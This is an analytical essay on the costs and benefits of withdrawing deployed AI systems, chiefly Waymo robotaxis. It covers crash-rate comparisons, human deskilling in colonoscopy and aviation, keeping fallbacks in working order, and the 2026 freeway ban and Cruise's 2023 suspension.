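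A better-known example is the period after the September 2001 attacks, when many Americans drove instead of flying. Driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying, so the switch very likely killed some of them. Researchers disagree about how many, because road deaths fluctuate anyway and some people who avoided flying stayed at home, which is the problem of q again.

Both cases are imperfect guides to a robotaxi suspension. In Austin, one kind of human driver mostly replaced another, so there was no reason to expect a large change in risk per mile. In 2001 the difference in risk was very large, but people changed their behaviour out of fear as well as because their options had changed. Somebody who has just heard that a driving model is defective might avoid all robotaxis or might switch to another company's.

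### How far to trust the crash record

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

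The weighting makes a large difference. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. If human drivers covered all the withdrawn miles, each million would add about six injury crashes in San Francisco and 1.4 in Phoenix. A calculation for another city should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rates are based on crashed vehicles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

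Waymo is assessing its own cars here. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, which helps, but an outside study is better. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that crash-tests cars. They read the federal reports on 736 crashes that driverless and supervised test cars had between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

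IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is almost the same. The study might slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because it compares Waymo crashes that ought to be reported with human crashes that were reported, and drivers often don't report crashes in order to protect their insurance premiums.

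The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, in a small sample. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, its best result among the three large markets, but that figure covers injury crashes, and many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. That is plausible, but anyone planning a withdrawal in San Francisco should estimate the harm with both figures.

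Withdrawal makes no difference when q equals 1 minus the reduction, so readers can easily see how much each comparison matters.

| Comparison | Reduction | Withdrawal adds crashes if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 82% | 0.18 |
| The same, without the allowance for unreported crashes | 74% | 0.26 |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 81% | 0.19 |
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 68% | 0.32 |
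| IIHS, police-reportable crashes in San Francisco | 35% | 0.65 |

The second row removes Waymo's entire allowance for unreported human crashes, which critics say inflates the human rate. The rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, but Waymo's cars still do much better. Waymo makes no such allowance when it counts crashes in which an airbag went off, and it still reports an 82% reduction in those. Unreported crashes are a source of error, but they could not reverse the result.

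Choosing which human drivers to compare against is harder. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. This "status quo", as Waymo calls it, is a sensible standard for judging a new technology, but the formula requires the crash rate of the people who would take over. Many of them would be ride-hailing drivers who are sober and at work, and Waymo notes that no suitable public data exist on such drivers. If they had half the average driver's rate of injury crashes, the ten extra crashes a week in the first table would fall to about four.

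Insurance claims provide a partial check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average driver. Claims data also don't depend on what the police record, but the study isn't independent because Waymo took part in it.

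Empty cars complicate the comparison because they have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes had no passenger on board. In a sample of crashes from several companies, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The figure rose to 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

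Self-driving cars sometimes travel empty, with no one inside to be injured, so comparing injury numbers exaggerates how much better the model drives. But a human-driven replacement always has at least one person in it, so part of the reduction in injuries is a real benefit that withdrawal would remove, and it belongs in an estimate of the harm.

### Harms that the average leaves out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not supposed to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Two people complained of back pain.

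Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, for the sound reason that police reports don't list a human-driven car that caused a crash without being part of it. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than human drivers do, the comparison will miss crashes that withdrawal would prevent. It also misses delays to ambulances, which Streetsblog USA lists along with illegal passing of school buses and parking in bike lanes.

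Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show whether they reduce deaths. On American roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. If that rate held on the streets Waymo uses, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, with about a 5% chance of none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the cars are safer, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths.

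Waymo's record includes one death in federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another driver, who fled. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault.

Serious injuries are the best substitute for now. Per million miles, Waymo's cars have had about 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. If human drivers took over all of Waymo's miles, there would be roughly one more such crash every nine days. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about 57 of these crashes and Waymo about three, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

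An average over past miles also omits any rare disaster that would affect the whole fleet but has not happened yet, which is a more troubling gap. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC that a big software change can bring new problems. Suppose a bad update made one in ten of Waymo's 4,488 cars injure someone before anybody stopped the fleet. Those 449 crashes would cancel about 36 weeks of the benefit at full replacement.

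The same problem arises whenever a company discovers a defect. The 0.67 is an average over many software versions, and if the defect is new, the company may have only a few weeks of driving from which to estimate the current version's crash rate. The freeway suspension of November 2026 is even harder to assess because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Some passengers presumably took the same cars by a slower route, so the model still drove some of the trips that would have used freeways.

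Streetsblog NYC raises the broader objection that injuries have not fallen in cities where Waymo operates. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. The article calls this a 2.6% rise, but by its own numbers the rise is 0.4%. Waymo had driven about 53.5 million miles in the area by the end of 2025. Even if every mile had replaced a human-driven one, Waymo's figures imply only about 320 fewer injury crashes, spread over several years and towns. Normal year-to-year changes could hide a reduction that small, so the city's totals are weak evidence for or against the safety of Waymo's cars.

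### Waiting for a better model

People worried about the harm of not having self-driving cars before there were large fleets to withdraw. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, they found that introducing the cars earlier would prevent more harm. Waymo uses this finding to argue against holding its cars back until they are perfect.

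A similar calculation applies to a company that has suspended its service and is deciding when to return. Suppose it could bring back its old model, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or wait six months for one with half that rate. If passengers used human-driven ride-hailing in the meantime, the wait would lead to about 270 additional injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the better model would then have about 1.3 fewer injury crashes a week than the old one, so it would take nearly four years to offset the additional crashes.

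A growing fleet would shorten that time. The main weakness of the calculation is that it depends on the old model being as safe as its record suggests, which a company that has just suspended its service usually has some reason to doubt. The uncertainty in 2017 was about how quickly future cars would improve, whereas a company that has just discovered a defect is unsure how safe its current car is.

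### People with no good alternative

H measures only crashes, so the formula counts a trip that nobody makes as a gain. This is absurd when a blind person misses a hospital appointment because the service is gone. Anyone estimating the harm of losing the service should count lost journeys separately.

In a survey by Giller and colleagues, 5.8% of ride-hailing trips would not have happened without ride-hailing. If the same share applied to Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California, about 21,000 trips a week would be lost. The number would be lower if Uber and Lyft were still available, and many of the lost trips would be trivial.

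Giller and colleagues also found that people without a car in the household, and people from racial or ethnic minorities, were the least likely to cancel a trip if ride-hailing disappeared. This suggests that they used it for trips they had to make, although UC Davis reports that the researchers want more evidence. Their trips may not be counted as lost, because they would still travel, perhaps by two buses or in a taxi they can barely afford.

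Robotaxis offer some disabled people benefits that human-driven taxis may not. Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's service in Houston because blind passengers can be confident that it will accept their guide dogs. The head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas praised it for letting people whose epilepsy limits their driving travel independently. Waymo chose and published both statements, so they are evidence of what some people value, but they don't show how many disabled people rely on the service.

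Other passengers may feel less safe without the service. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that women in a University of Southern California survey of Los Angeles County felt much safer from harassment in a Waymo than in an Uber or Lyft. Only about 5% of residents had used a driverless car in the past year, so the number affected is still small. But a woman who has stopped taking taxis at night might not go back to them during a suspension.

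An average across all passengers would hide the harm to those who have no other way to make essential trips, since most riders can easily book a ride through another app. A company could ask regular passengers in advance whether they have an alternative, and arrange taxis for those who don't. This would cost little as long as robotaxis carry a small share of a city's travellers and plenty of human drivers are still working.

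## How to keep people and simpler systems able to take over

If Waymo suspended its service tomorrow, most of its passengers could call an Uber, because thousands of people in the same cities still drive for a living. But nobody is responsible for making sure those drivers remain available. An organisation usually adopts a model while its old way of working still works well, and the old way then deteriorates unless somebody keeps paying to maintain it.

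When the model handles the routine cases, staff get less practice. Experienced people leave, and their successors learn the job with the model running. A hospital might throw out its paper charts, or a factory might let the support contract for an old controller lapse. Emergency procedures also go out of date, for example by naming a supervisor who has retired.

The harm from withdrawing a model can therefore grow even if the model never improves. Suppose a model misses 10 dangerous cases in every 1,000, and the staff who previously did the job missed 30. Withdrawing the model in the first month would cause 20 extra misses per 1,000. If the staff would miss 60 after five years of relying on it, withdrawing it then would lead to 50 extra misses. Managers might conclude that the model had become more valuable, although only the staff's performance had changed.

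A better AI model can leave people less able to take over when it fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why with a mathematical model of an organisation where people and an automated checker look for errors together. When the checker catches nearly everything, extra human skill catches little more, so a manager who is minimising costs stops paying for practice. The manager foresees the loss of skill but accepts it because it is cheaper on average. In their illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements.

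### Doctors who got used to AI

The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

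Budzyń and colleagues suspect that these doctors came to rely too much on the AI and were less motivated and less focused when it was off. The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma in three months, since they had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. The difference matters for withdrawal because attention might recover within days of the model's removal, while a lost skill would need retraining.

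The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain, as he writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. With more patients to see, the doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

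Some of the other results don't fit simple deskilling well. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it. Either they had become less careful even with its help, or something else lowered the figures. About two thirds of the shortfall came from five of the 19 doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%.

These figures also show how easily an organisation could overestimate a model. After the AI arrived, detection with it was 2.9 points higher than detection without it, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before it arrived.

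A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 came closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
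|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline might have faded once the AI was gone. That is plausible, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he has no obvious reason to favor either.

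The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their figures are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. And an average over the whole final phase could hide poor performance in the first week, when people would be least prepared after an emergency withdrawal.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline across 4,712 matched patients. But the team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, and three more years of experience could have masked some loss. The evidence that AI causes lasting skill loss in medicine is therefore thin. The Polish study is the only direct evidence of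 such loss in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

### Pilots and drivers

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of their automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, though only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude.

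The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to set it off more often. People who take over from a driving or diagnostic model would also need to work out what is happening and which readings to believe.

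Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they started using automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Other studies suggest that hand-flying skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul crews, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate.

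Studies of drivers are shorter, and their results conflict. Ten people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month became more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. That describes how they supervised the system, and they might still have driven well without it. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, measured drivers in a simulator before, during and after they used a lane-keeping system. They held their position in the lane less steadily afterward than before.

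By contrast, *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, found that drivers' responses to emergencies got no worse as they got used to simple driver assistance, according to a summary by Safe Home Alabama, a road-safety site. But those drivers still had the system, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when drivers lose it.

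### If fewer people drive

Robotaxi passengers may go years without driving, and researchers have apparently not yet measured how this affects their driving. PACTS (2023), a British advisory council on transport safety, warned that people who often use self-driving systems may become worse at controlling a car and spotting hazards. This is a reasonable projection, and most of what can be said about how a city would lose its human drivers is also projection.

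Some self-driving cars already have no place for a human driver. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so firefighters could move them during the San Francisco blackout. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds cars without a steering wheel or pedals. If Zoox withdrew its driving model, it couldn't hire people to drive them, and the city would lose the cars along with the model.

Ride-hailing drivers could disappear fairly quickly. Start-ups could replace Uber and Lyft quickly in Austin largely because the drivers and their cars were still there. After robotaxis had carried most passengers for several years, a start-up might find few drivers to recruit. If robotaxis carry 10% of a city's ride-hailing trips and the number of human drivers has shrunk to match, a withdrawal leaves each driver with 11% more trips to cover. At 50%, each driver has twice as many trips to cover, and at 80%, five times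 as many.

Replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers is currently manageable. Covering its roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California would take about 6,000 drivers, if each worked 30 hours a week and completed two trips an hour. YipitData's receipts show little sign so far that Waymo is taking work from Uber's drivers. But drivers can quit within weeks if their earnings fall, and each new driver needs a suitable car, insurance and a background check.

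The general ability to drive would decline much more slowly. If people drive for about 60 years, roughly one driver in 60 stops driving each year and is replaced by a new one. Even if half of all young people stopped learning to drive, the share of adults who can drive would fall by less than one percentage point a year. Most of the fall would be among young people in cities with robotaxis, who are also the people a suspension would be most likely to strand. Licence records would understate the problem, since they include people who passed a test at 18 and haven't driven since.

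### What it costs to keep a fallback

Some industries make practice compulsory. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Rules like these are easy to check, but three landings may not give pilots practice in the navigation and diagnosis that the 747 pilots struggled with.

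Repeating familiar emergencies may not help much either. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who didn't, possibly because their training covered only a few well-known failures. Drills should therefore vary, and staff shouldn't know in advance what has gone wrong. Simulators make this safe. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) explains that airline trainers routinely introduce faults so that pilots learn to diagnose a problem as well as fly the plane.

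Practising on real work without AI can harm people. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If a clinic did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to keep its doctors in practice, they would miss adenomas in about eight more patients. Today's patients would bear that harm for the sake of future ones, so recorded cases and simulators should provide as much of the practice as they can. The Polish doctors were already working without AI nearly half the time, which suggests that such practice isn't enough to maintain skills unless someone checks the results and gives the doctors feedback.

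People also avoid practice that could get them into trouble. In a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said pilots were reluctant to fly by hand because monitoring software might flag their deviations. According to the survey, many airlines also discourage or forbid manual flying in normal service.

Practice doesn't help if there are too few people, so some organisations will also need reserve staff. Suppose a city keeps 1,000 drivers in reserve by paying each $30 an hour to drive four hours a week. That would cost $6.2 million a year, minus fares. If the city called them up for 30 hours a week, they could make 60,000 trips a week, about a sixth of Waymo's current total in California. The money would look wasted in any year without a suspension, so somebody would probably have to require the spending.

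A reserve must also last until newly trained people are ready. Suppose an organisation needs 100 competent people, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes a year to train replacements. By Gan and Gan's arithmetic, it should start with 137, because that number will fall to 123, then 111, then 100 before the first trainees can help. An organisation that starts with 100 and promises to retrain people when the need arises will be short-handed for most of the year.

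Older software stays the same while the equipment around it changes. A driving model from two years ago may not accept data from this year's cameras, and it still needs security updates. Engineers can run it in the background on live data and compare its choices with the main model's, if they have spare computing power and somebody who still understands the old code. It should also sometimes control the car, because a program can do well in the background and still fail to operate the brakes. A company could have the simple stopping controller stop each car in the depot once a day. For Waymo's 4,488 cars, that would mean about 1.6 million trials a year, but none would test stopping at freeway speed.

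### Noticing that the fallback has stopped working

Gan and Gan report that US government auditors concluded in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Nine years later, 30% of the airlines in Halldale's report admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The regulator and airlines had decades of warning about this problem, so a hospital or robotaxi company that adopted its model two years ago is unlikely to be doing better without deliberate effort.

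The remedy is a testable minimum standard, such as "the night shift can answer 95% of emergency calls within 15 seconds for eight hours without the model". Unlike "staff can take over", which is too vague, this specifies the quality, workload and duration. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring staff to detect at least half of all errors during any interruption adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15%.

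A decline shows up slowly in ordinary records. A clinic would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies from before a fall like the one in Poland, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing the fall at the usual 5% significance level. A doctor who does 200 a year would need more than four years to produce each set. Test cases with known answers work much faster because every case can contain something to find. About 100 cases in each round are enough to notice a fall from 90% to 75%.

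| Fallback | Regular test | Sign that it has stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who make the decisions | Test cases, without the model | They find fewer problems than the minimum allows |
| Reserve staff | An unannounced call-up on a busy evening | Too few arrive in time |
| Older software | Full control for one quiet shift | It won't start, or needs a part nobody sells |
| Ride-hailing drivers | A count of those who worked in the past 90 days | Their spare hours can't cover the robotaxis' busiest evening |
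| Written procedure | A newcomer follows it alone | They have to ask somebody what it means |

If a manager cancels a drill because switching the model off for an hour at a quiet time might get somebody hurt, the fallback has already stopped working. The organisation should then immediately stop cutting staff and scrapping old equipment, because retraining will take months.

If the model fails before the retraining is finished, staff can compensate a little by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if staff wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption, up from 21.5%. This wastes a lot of time on unnecessary checks, but it requires no new skills and can begin the same day.

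## How much to withdraw, and who decides

An organisation that has kept its fallback in working order can withdraw a model safely, but it still has to decide how much of the model to withdraw. If Waymo discovers a defect, it can send out new software and change nothing else, take every car off the road for good, or choose one of several measures in between.

### From a software fix to the end of the service

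| Measure | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the software | Removes the defect, if engineers have understood it | The defect stays in use until the fix is ready |
| Bar a road type or weather condition | Keeps cars away from where the defect matters | Some trips get longer or become impossible |
| Put a human driver back in the car | Somebody can overrule the model | One employee per car, who may stop paying attention |
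| Return to an older version | Removes a newly introduced defect quickly | Brings back faults that engineers have fixed since |
| Suspend a city | Ends a danger tied to local roads or weather | Everyone there loses the service |
| End the service | Ends all harm from the model | All of the model's benefit, permanently |

A software fix is attractive because passengers lose nothing, but it can fail without anyone noticing for months. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus, then set off again while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars already had new software when Waymo filed its report, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had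 failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

Restricting a model's use can also fail. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for another recall, according to NHTSA. A month later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because cars had driven into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). A street can flood even when the city's forecast looks acceptable, so the car still has to recognise the water itself.

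A restriction is reliable only if the car can follow it without using the ability that has failed. The car's map shows where the freeways are, so a freeway ban is easy to follow. A ban on construction zones is much harder to follow, because the car must first recognise the zone. If engineers can't reliably keep the car out of the situations where a defect matters, they have to withdraw more of the service than the defect would justify.

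Putting drivers back in the cars keeps the service running and lets engineers continue collecting evidence, but it is expensive. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars ran 16 hours a day, the company would need about 12,600 full-time drivers, who would cost $15 million a week at $30 an hour. The drivers would also have to stay alert while the model did nearly all the driving, which people find difficult. This measure is not possible in cars without a steering wheel.

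Returning to an older version works best when a recent update caused the problem. But a version from before December 2025 would bring back the school bus fault that a later update was meant to remove.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for companies that have finished testing, lets the state impose some further restrictions, such as fewer cars in an area or shorter hours. These could be useful for freeways, where road crews often close lanes at night. Keeping the cars off freeways after dark might remove much of the danger without affecting daytime trips.

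### A rule for choosing

Suppose a company keeps a defective model on the road for T weeks while engineers prepare a fix, and the cars drive m miles a week. The defect adds harm of d per mile. But the model, apart from its defect, also avoids harm of b per mile compared with however people would otherwise travel. Withdrawing the model prevents the first harm and gives up the second benefit, and the act of stopping causes a one-off harm, S. The company should therefore withdraw the model when:

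m × T × (d − b) > S

For Waymo, b is about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles if all its passengers would switch to human-driven ride-hailing. Suppose a defect affects 3% of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles and adds 20 injury crashes per million affected miles, and a fix will take six weeks. If we ignore S for now, the company's choices compare as follows.

| Over six weeks | Withdraw the affected 3% | Withdraw everything |
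|---|---|---|
| Miles withdrawn | 0.72 million | 24 million |
| Injury crashes prevented by removing the defect | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Injury crashes added by other travel | 1.9 | 62.4 |
| Net effect | 12.5 fewer | 48 more |

The narrow restriction is clearly worthwhile, but full withdrawal does far more harm than good. Full withdrawal would be justified only if the defect added more than 87 injury crashes per million affected miles, about 23 times human drivers' total injury crash rate.

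A company has to apply the rule separately to each part of the service that can be withdrawn by itself. Applying it only to the fleet as a whole is an easy mistake. Spread over all the miles, this defect adds just 0.6 injury crashes per million, well below b, so a manager looking at the average might wrongly conclude that the company should do nothing.

If cars can finish their trips and park, S is close to zero, and the rule is simply to withdraw the model if d is greater than b. The length of the withdrawal then affects how much harm is at stake but not which choice is better. When stopping is dangerous, the length can change which choice is better. If stopping would cause one injury crash, the narrow restriction in the example would take about three and a half days to make up for it. If a fix were due tomorrow, the company should leave the cars running until it can install the fix.

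### What the rule leaves out

The main difficulty is that nobody knows d on the first day. A company may know of a handful of incidents, none with injuries, and have only a rough idea of how many miles its cars drove under similar conditions. Waiting for a good estimate means leaving a defective system in use, possibly until somebody gets hurt.

A narrow restriction does little harm if the suspected defect turns out to be harmless. In the example, a week without the affected 3% would then have led to about 0.3 extra injury crashes, compared with about 10 for a week without the whole fleet. It is therefore reasonable to restrict part of a service on weak evidence and review the decision as more comes in, but to require much better evidence before withdrawing everything.

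The rule also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Passengers chose to ride in the robotaxi and can usually choose another car, but a road worker standing behind cones gets little from its freeway service and could die if a car drives into the closed lane. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who usually rely partly on eye contact with drivers.

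Pedestrians and other drivers also avoid injuries if Waymo's cars crash less often, so passengers don't receive the whole benefit. But a regulator could reasonably give extra weight to a danger that falls on a small group who can't avoid it. The regulator should say how much extra weight, because a large enough weight would justify withdrawing almost anything.

Injury crashes are a crude unit. Hitting a work crew at freeway speed is likely to do much more harm than a typical injury crash on a city street, so counting each as one crash would understate d.

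Most of the numbers come from the company, which loses money during a withdrawal, so its estimate of b may be too high and its estimate of d too low, even if nobody is dishonest.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo tried several of the narrower measures before California intervened. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, as another had on 11 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

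Waymo did not decide on a recall until 8 June, but it did not need one to keep its cars off freeways. On 16 June it began installing software meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones and slow them down when they might be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Bay Area freeways came later: *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still described their return as imminent on 30 July.

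Despite the fix, eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo then narrowed its cars' operating domain to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars entered closed lanes, Infobae reports.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state cited three cars that entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers slowing traffic. It also said these incidents followed earlier restrictions and fixes, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so the state acted on a pattern of near misses.

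Waymo hasn't said how much of its driving was on freeways, so the rule provides only a rough check. If the share was 10%, its cars drove about 2.3 million freeway miles between 1 October and 9 November and had about five closed-lane incidents per million freeway miles. None of the eleven incidents caused an injury, which is statistically compatible with a chance of injury per incident anywhere from almost zero to about 24%. At the top of that range, d would be about 1.1 injury crashes per million freeway miles.

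That is less than the 2.6 for b, so by a simple count the ban would fail the test. But 2.6 is probably too high for freeways, because human drivers crash less often per mile there than on city streets, and many passengers would still take a Waymo by a slower route. If b were 1, and a crash into a work crew counted as five ordinary injury crashes, d would be over five times b. The result therefore depends on the value of b for freeways and the weight given to work-crew crashes, and nobody had measured either.

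The ban was still sensible. Even with the higher value of b, taking the cars off every freeway in the country would add only about one injury crash a week. There was also much less reason to trust Waymo with a narrower measure, because neither the June software nor the November restriction had kept its cars out of closed lanes.

The company then paused freeway rides everywhere else. California's authority ends at the state line, but the company uses the same software in other states, and some of the April incidents had happened in Arizona. A company that accepts the evidence in one state needs a good reason to keep using the same model on similar roads in another. Local differences in how crews mark closures might justify this, but someone would have to test whether they affect the model's performance.

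Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its metropolitan areas, so most of its service continued. Phil Koopman said the biggest effect on the business would probably be on airport trips, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that losing freeways could change routes, journey times and how Waymo's prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft. Most of these effects are inconvenience and lost revenue, which should count for much less than injuries.

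### Cruise's suspension

California had a stronger reason to distrust Cruise and responded with a much wider withdrawal. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the California DMV suspended the company's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. It concluded that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

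The second finding concerned a video of the crash. The department said Cruise had first shown officials footage that ended before the car dragged the woman, and that they had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later found that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing all of it, but that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

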